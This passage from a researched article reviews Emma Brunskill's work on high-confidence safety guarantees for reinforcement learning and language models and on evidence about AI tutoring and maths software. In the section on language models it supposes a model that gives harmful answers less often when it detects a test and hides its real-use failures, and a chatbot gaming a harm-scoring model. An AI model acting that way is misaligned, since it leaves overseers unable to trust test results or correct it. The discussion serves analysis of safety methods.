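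Brunskill told the Georgia Tech audience that this took about 1,000 samples, more than standard methods needed to produce a policy. Average performance was slightly lower than with the other methods at first, then about the same. Those methods could remain unfair even with plenty of data because their objective didn't include avoiding unfairness. The researchers planted the bias themselves, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can avoid a known kind of unfairness, but not how common such unfairness is in real tutoring software. RobinHood also chose only one action per person, not a course of lessons.

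*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood is hard to scale to large, complex datasets, partly because of its high-probability guarantee, and that its performance may drop severely. Brunskill's results suggest that the loss was small in the cases her group tried. Both can be true, because a guarantee reduces performance more when there are more policies to search and more groups to protect.

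In the Stanford Engineering interview, Russ Altman asked Brunskill about cases where making a system fair means doing worse for one group. She replied that society should decide such cases, not computer scientists. She said regulations often forbid systematic discrimination already, and constraints are a way to make algorithms comply with them.

The method suits this division of labour because the person who sets a limit doesn't need to understand the algorithm. But laws against discrimination rarely specify a numerical limit. In one of the grade experiments, the researchers allowed the shares of men and women predicted to do well to differ by up to 15 percentage points, a figure they chose for illustration. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a website by members of the team, explains that several common definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. In practice, the designer may well have to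 choose between them.

### Harms nobody has written down

Brunskill's lab is part of AI Safety @Stanford, according to her biographies for AISTATS and the ASU+GSV Summit. Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) defines AI safety broadly to include accidents, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. Her published guarantees mostly concern accidents, in which misleading data or an incomplete objective causes a system to harm people while performing its intended task.

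In the Science paper, Thomas and colleagues call the potential for machine learning to cause harm, "including catastrophic harm", a pressing concern, and cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But they set aside two problems central to that literature: giving machines human-like values, and preventing behaviour that the user never considered. Brunskill takes no position on loss of control, AI regulation or open letters about AI risk in the Georgia Tech lecture, the Altman interview or her research statement. Her lab belongs to a safety group, but that isn't evidence of her position on these issues.

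Brunskill said in the lecture that she wouldn't deal at all with "unknown unknowns", the harms that users fail to foresee. When an audience member asked what to do about them, she suggested keeping a default policy that experts designed and trust, as one might for flying a plane, and returning to it when the system detects a failure. She said the problem is very hard without any idea of where failures might occur, and that the remaining option is to detect trouble quickly and hand over to a human.

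This works well for the insulin calculator. The doctor's original settings are a sensible default, and a glucose monitor can detect trouble within hours. It is much harder to detect that a tutor is slowly putting a child off mathematics. The algorithm also relies on a default, because it treats "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. That is reasonable if the old policy stays in place and was acceptable, but it leaves open what to do when the old policy is dangerous.

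Proofs were only part of what made aviation, the source of her comparison, safe. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford engineer whose early work led to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, told Stanford HAI that decades of small steps, testing and some risk-taking also contributed. He argues that simulations can only help build a case for safety, because there is no hard guarantee that the model is missing nothing. He recommends a limited deployment after the simulations, so that engineers can learn from real-world use before expanding it.

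### When the system keeps changing

A Seldonian guarantee covers a single run of the algorithm. If a school reruns it every month with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve policies breaks the limit could be as high as 60%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest methods to control the error over the whole sequence, but they leave the work to others. This is a significant gap for Brunskill, who wants systems to keep improving with experience.

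Like a regret bound, the guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same, so a tutor that kept within its limit on harm with last year's students may exceed it with this year's. Confounding can also bias the estimate of harm, and a high-confidence upper bound based on a biased estimate can be too low.

### Guarantees for language models

Thomas's group has since applied the method to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) start with the usual way of training a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The researchers train two such models, one to score helpfulness and the other harm. They then make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping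 its estimated harm below a deliberately strict limit. They run a t-test on held-back prompts and release the chatbot only if the upper bound on its average harm score is low enough.

They tried this on three small open models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared answers from one of these models with answers from a similar method that has no guarantee. On 100 prompts, it rated the new model's answers more helpful in 55% and less helpful in 30%. It rated them less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

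To check the guarantee, they repeated the process 30 times with the smallest model, allowing a 10% chance of failure. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, that is barely enough to rule out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. Another experiment, with a single trial at each of five limits, was more informative. At the two strictest limits, the rival method produced a model that broke the limit, while the new method's model stayed within it.

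The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it applies to the harm model's score, which is only a proxy for harm. A chatbot could learn to write answers that the harm model wrongly rates as safe. The limit also applies to the average, so many harmless answers can offset a few dangerous ones. In the comparisons, 1% to 3% of the new models' answers still scored as harmful. That rate might be acceptable for rude remarks but would be far too high for instructions that could help someone kill people.

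Chittepu and colleagues also assume that the prompts people send after release resemble those in the test. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since users may rephrase a harmful request until it gets through. A system open to the public has to handle people who are looking for its weak points, a problem that a patient's body doesn't pose for an insulin calculator.

A more capable model could break the assumption by itself if it could detect when it was being tested. Suppose it gave harmful answers to 1% of test prompts but to 10% of the same prompts in real use. It would meet the 5% limit in the earlier example, and adding test prompts wouldn't reveal the higher rate. Brunskill's fallback of returning to a trusted policy would help only if someone noticed the failures in real use, and a model that could detect a test might also be able to hide those failures.

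## What does she say about AI and language models in education, and what does the evidence show?

Brunskill has said much more about education than about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2020, she gave Altman her reasons for focusing on education, which were poverty, retraining, and the ease of copying good software to places without good schools. In a more recent Stanford University interview, *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*, she discusses the sharp decline in maths performance among American fourth- and eighth-graders, particularly since the pandemic. She says this robs the children of opportunities and "robs our society of their contributions".

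In 2020 she mostly discussed software that learns which activity to give each student next. By 2026 her emphasis had shifted to whether software that schools already have helps students in ordinary classrooms. Both topics concern how the same students would have done under different teaching, but the newer work doesn't use reinforcement learning. She points out that classrooms still make little use of some educational technology that has existed for decades and has good evidence behind it. One reason may be that *mastery learning* software, which lets a student move on only after showing that she understands, leaves teachers with students at different points in the material.

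### Two tutors from before ChatGPT

*QuizBot* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which Brunskill co-authored, presented a chatbot that quizzes college students on science, safety and English vocabulary. According to the Stanford HCI Group's *A Dialogue-based Adaptive Learning System for Factual Knowledge*, 76 students used both the chatbot and a flashcard app, and they got over 20% more answers right with the chatbot. Both programs chose the next question with the same algorithm, so better sequencing can't explain the difference. Brunskill attributed it largely to students spending longer studying with the chatbot (Stanford University, 2019). That is an advantage in an app that people use in their own time, but it matters less to a teacher with a fixed lesson, because the result doesn't show that a minute with the chatbot teaches more than a minute with flashcards.

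The second tutor did use RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023) asked children in grades three to five to work out whether a boat with a 320-ounce limit could carry a box of chocolates. When a child typed a message, an AI guide replied with a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. It based its choice on eight features, including the child's pre-test score and anxiety about maths. The reward was mainly the child's improvement on an eight-question test, with a penalty of eight points if the child quit. A control group did the same task without the guide, hints or story.

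In the first study, 258 children with the guide gained 0.84 points on average and 68 without it gained 0.44. In the second, the researchers froze a version of the policy and tried it on new children. The 17 who had it gained 0.70 points on average, while the 18 controls lost 0.22. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant. The paper's title refers to children who began with two points or fewer and who gained about two points with the guide in both studies. The strongest evidence that they did better than similar controls comes from a dozen children in the second study, and it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons the team made.

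Even a clear result would not have shown that RL was responsible, because the control group also lacked the story and the hints. A guide that chose its replies at random would have been a better comparison. The study is more informative about how quickly the system learns. Brunskill had told Altman that a system should learn from a few hundred students, but this one's policy had still not stabilized after 28 updates over 269 children. Ruan and colleagues think this was mainly because the mix of children kept changing as they recruited from new places.

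### GPT-4 in a programming course

In spring 2023, Brunskill and her colleagues tested what happens when a course simply offers students a chatbot, using Code in Place, a free online programming course (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024, *The GPT Surprise*). They randomly chose 3,581 of its 5,831 active students to receive an email about GPT-4 and a button for it on the course page. Nine days later, everyone could take an optional exam.

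Only 14.2% of the students with access to the chatbot used it before the exam, but offering it lowered exam participation to 44.1%, compared with 48.4% in the control group. Homework completion fell by a similar amount. Both differences remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results surprised the team because earlier experiments that advertised new features in this course had all raised engagement.

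Using the chatbot can hardly account for the whole 4.3-point drop. Of the students who used it, 62.4% took the exam, and about 93% of them would have had to take it without the chatbot to explain a drop that large. The announcement probably discouraged some students from taking the exam. Nie and colleagues suggest it reminded them that AI might take the programming jobs they were hoping for. The drop was largest among students aged 23 to 40 and those with a little coding experience, which fits that explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

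The evidence that GPT-4 helped people learn is weaker. Among students who took the exam, those with access scored 0.9 points higher on average, and about a fifth of those with access had used the chatbot. If access changed only the scores of students who used it, the gain for each user was about 0.9 / 0.20 = 4.5 points. The team's preferred estimate, which uses a model to fill in scores for students who skipped the exam, is 6.9 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14.1, and is not significant after correction.

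The simpler estimate also has a selection problem, because the offer changed who took the exam. If the students it discouraged from taking it would have averaged about 77, roughly ten points below the rest, their absence alone would produce the 0.9-point difference. Filling in the missing scores corrects for this only as far as the course records explain why students skipped the exam.

The paper's abstract also presents an encouraging result for students from the least developed countries, whose participation rose from 27.5% to 42.3% with the offer. This group had only 180 students, and the difference is not significant after correction either.

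These findings come from one voluntary course in 2023. A newer experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found clearer benefits. A single study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Access to AI added roughly a quarter of that gain, and part of the benefit remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated the immediate result.

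### Simulating lessons and students

At a Stanford summit in February 2025, Brunskill said generative AI could speed up education research, where innovation often takes decades, according to Stanford HAI's *AI+Education Summit* (2025). Her team was testing ways to use AI to simulate and improve teaching materials, which human experts would then evaluate. getAbstract's *2025 AI+Education Summit* (2025), a summary of the session's video, mentions an AI that evaluates and improves maths worksheets. It adds that such evaluations do not always match those of human educators, and that current models struggle to simulate how students learn over time.

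Brunskill said in 2020 that there was no good simulator for human learning, and simulated students face the same difficulty. A language model may be able to produce a plausible wrong answer to a fractions problem. To predict which of two lessons works better, it would also have to reproduce the mistakes students would still make a week after each lesson.

Expert review is also a limited check. In Refraction, the designers' order of lessons did no better than a random one. Brunskill says in the Stanford interview that most people, herself included, can't reliably guess which educational technologies work. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with teachers would therefore repeat their mistakes, but it could still save time by removing poor worksheets before a trial with real students.

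### Six hours of maths a year

Brunskill's main recent study, *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (Eames, Brunskill and colleagues, 2026), deals with outcomes in schools. It analysed three years of data on more than 200,000 American students whose school districts had licensed a maths program from Khan Academy, a non-profit that makes mastery learning software. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in January 2026.

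Two of the five authors, Bogdan Yamkovenko and Kodi Weatherholtz, work at Khan Academy, and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board. Stanford later added her role to the interview. The code is public, but the data belong to Khan Academy and the testing company NWEA. According to the study's *Replication Package* (2025), the data will stay private, though researchers can ask about access.

The study was not a randomised trial, so the team had to deal with confounding. Motivated students practise more and might have improved anyway. The team therefore replaced each student's own practice time with the average of her classmates' time. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that, for a student in a class of 30, this means using the average of the other 29. If she starts practising more because her parents have hired a tutor, the figure used for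 her doesn't change.

The team also compared students and teachers with themselves in other years, a technique called *fixed effects*. This removes lasting differences, such as a child's general ability or a teacher's skill, and leaves a comparison between years when a class used the software more and years when it used it less.

That comparison would still be misleading if teachers used more software in the same years that they improved in other ways. To check, the researchers ran a placebo test on reading, which better teaching in general should improve but maths practice should barely affect. They found no link between changes in maths practice and reading scores. Teachers in the same school also tended to change their usage together, which suggests that school policy caused many of the changes. The results were essentially the same when the researchers used the average for the whole school.

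These checks are good evidence against a general improvement in teaching, but weaker evidence against one confined to maths. A school that decides to take maths more seriously may buy the software and hire a maths coach in the same year, and neither the reading test nor the school average would reveal the coach's contribution.

The gains were small. A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored 0.031 SD higher than it would have with no practice, enough to move a median student to about the 51st percentile. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the projected gain is 0.085 SD, which would move the same student to about the 53rd. Brunskill told Stanford that the low usage surprised her. When she says students use the program for about six hours, people assume she means per week. The benefit also rose roughly linearly with practice, whereas she had expected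 students to need some minimum amount before it helped. The data run only to about 30 hours a year, so they don't show what would happen if software replaced most of the curriculum.

Higher-achieving students gained the most, partly because they practised longer and got through more skills. They also gained more from each hour, according to *From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact* (Guo, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), a report on a conference where Brunskill presented the study. When the researchers counted skills mastered instead of hours, stronger and weaker students benefited more equally. Brunskill therefore advises teachers to focus on progress through the program rather than time spent.

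That advice is plausible but harder to establish than the effect of practice time. Mastering a skill is a form of learning, so classes that master more skills would probably do better on tests whatever their teachers focus on. The number of skills mastered would also be a risky target, for the same reason that success rates in tutoring software are.

### The 5 percent problem

Laurence Holt, an adviser at the XQ Institute, set out the main objection to this kind of software in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024). An earlier study by Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used the program as recommended, but only 4.7% of students did. Holt found the same pattern with other products. He argues that most students see minimal gains, if any, and that the few who do well might have done as well with any kind of practice, including on paper. He also describes a class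 where students avoided the program's explanatory videos because it counted them as hints and took points off.

The PNAS study's design answers the part of this objection about motivation. It averages results across whole classes rather than comparing keen students with less keen classmates, so Brunskill can fairly say that the benefit is not limited to a few enthusiastic students.

The results do support Holt on the size of the benefit, though. At the recommended 30 minutes a week, the projected gain is 0.085 SD, about a third of the earlier 0.26. The two studies covered different students, but one would expect a difference like this if much of the older figure reflected who chose to practise. At ordinary levels of use, the gain is 0.031 SD, which most people would call minimal. Holt also warned that such programs could widen the gap between stronger and weaker students, which is more likely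 given that stronger students gain more per hour.

Schools can address low usage by supervising practice. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* describes an experiment in government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. Grimaldi, a Khan Academy scientist, reports the results in the review *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*. Students whose school had a supervisor to ensure about an hour of practice a week scored 0.44 to 0.47 SD higher than students who had the software but no supervisor. At the PNAS rate of 0.0047 SD per hour, even 40 extra hours would add only 0.19 SD, so either an hour of practice raised scores far more in these schools or the supervisors helped in other ways.

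### An AI tutor that students seldom used

The PNAS study measured practice without an AI tutor. Brunskill told Stanford that generative AI changes the kind of instruction available, because a student can now have a Socratic dialogue with the program. She said researchers want to know what effect this has.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), published in August 2026, reports a trial that provides some of the best evidence so far. Philip Oreopoulos, who also worked on the PNAS study, and Nina Low randomly assigned whole grades within each of 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo, its AI tutor, for two school years. The students were below grade level in maths and already attended remedial sessions scheduled for 25 to 40 minutes a day.

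Khanmigo guides students with questions instead of giving them answers. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier experiment that supports this approach. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while students who used a version limited to guidance did not do worse.

Being in a Khanmigo grade raised maths scores by about 0.06 SD over a school year. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second. These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores improved. For students who took part throughout the second year, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD. The comparison was also demanding because, as Khan Academy points out, 14 of the 18 schools used other maths software in their control grades.

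The results don't show that the AI tutor added anything. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. In the PNAS study, the average gain was 0.0047 without an AI tutor, and 0.0086 in classrooms that were efficient at turning practice into mastered skills. But Oreopoulos and Low's trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the 95% interval for its estimate runs from just below zero to about 0.015, so a large contribution from the tutor is also possible.

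Usage records make it unlikely that Khanmigo made a large contribution. In the second year, 96% of students sent it at least one message, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically during exercises, with no detectable change in how often students used it.

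QuizBot did well largely because students studied with it for longer. Students spent little time with Khanmigo, although it could hold a far better conversation. This may be because QuizBot started the exchange by asking questions, whereas a student who is stuck on Khan Academy has to work out what she doesn't understand and then ask for help. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement, more than access, now limits AI tutoring in schools like these.

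### The combination lock

Brunskill presented the Khan Academy study at a Stanford conference on 24 April 2026. Guo and colleagues report that she closed by urging the field to stop looking for a silver bullet in education and to treat AI as one piece of a "combination lock" of many small effects.

The sizes of the effects support her. Oreopoulos and Low put the average benefit of human tutoring at about 0.3 SD, so it would take roughly four gains of 0.08 SD to match it, provided that they added up in full. They may not, because a combination lock opens only when every number is right. If the metaphor holds, some measures work only alongside others, and a trial of one measure by itself could find no effect even if that measure was essential.

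In the Stanford interview, Brunskill describes this as a research question and wants to know what happens when schools combine such programs with other help or continue them for several years. The Tennessee trial offers an early and rather discouraging hint about continuing them. In its second year, students new to the program gained 0.219 SD, while those who had already been in it for a year gained 0.093 SD. Oreopoulos and Low treat this comparison as exploratory because it rests on a smaller and less representative group of students.
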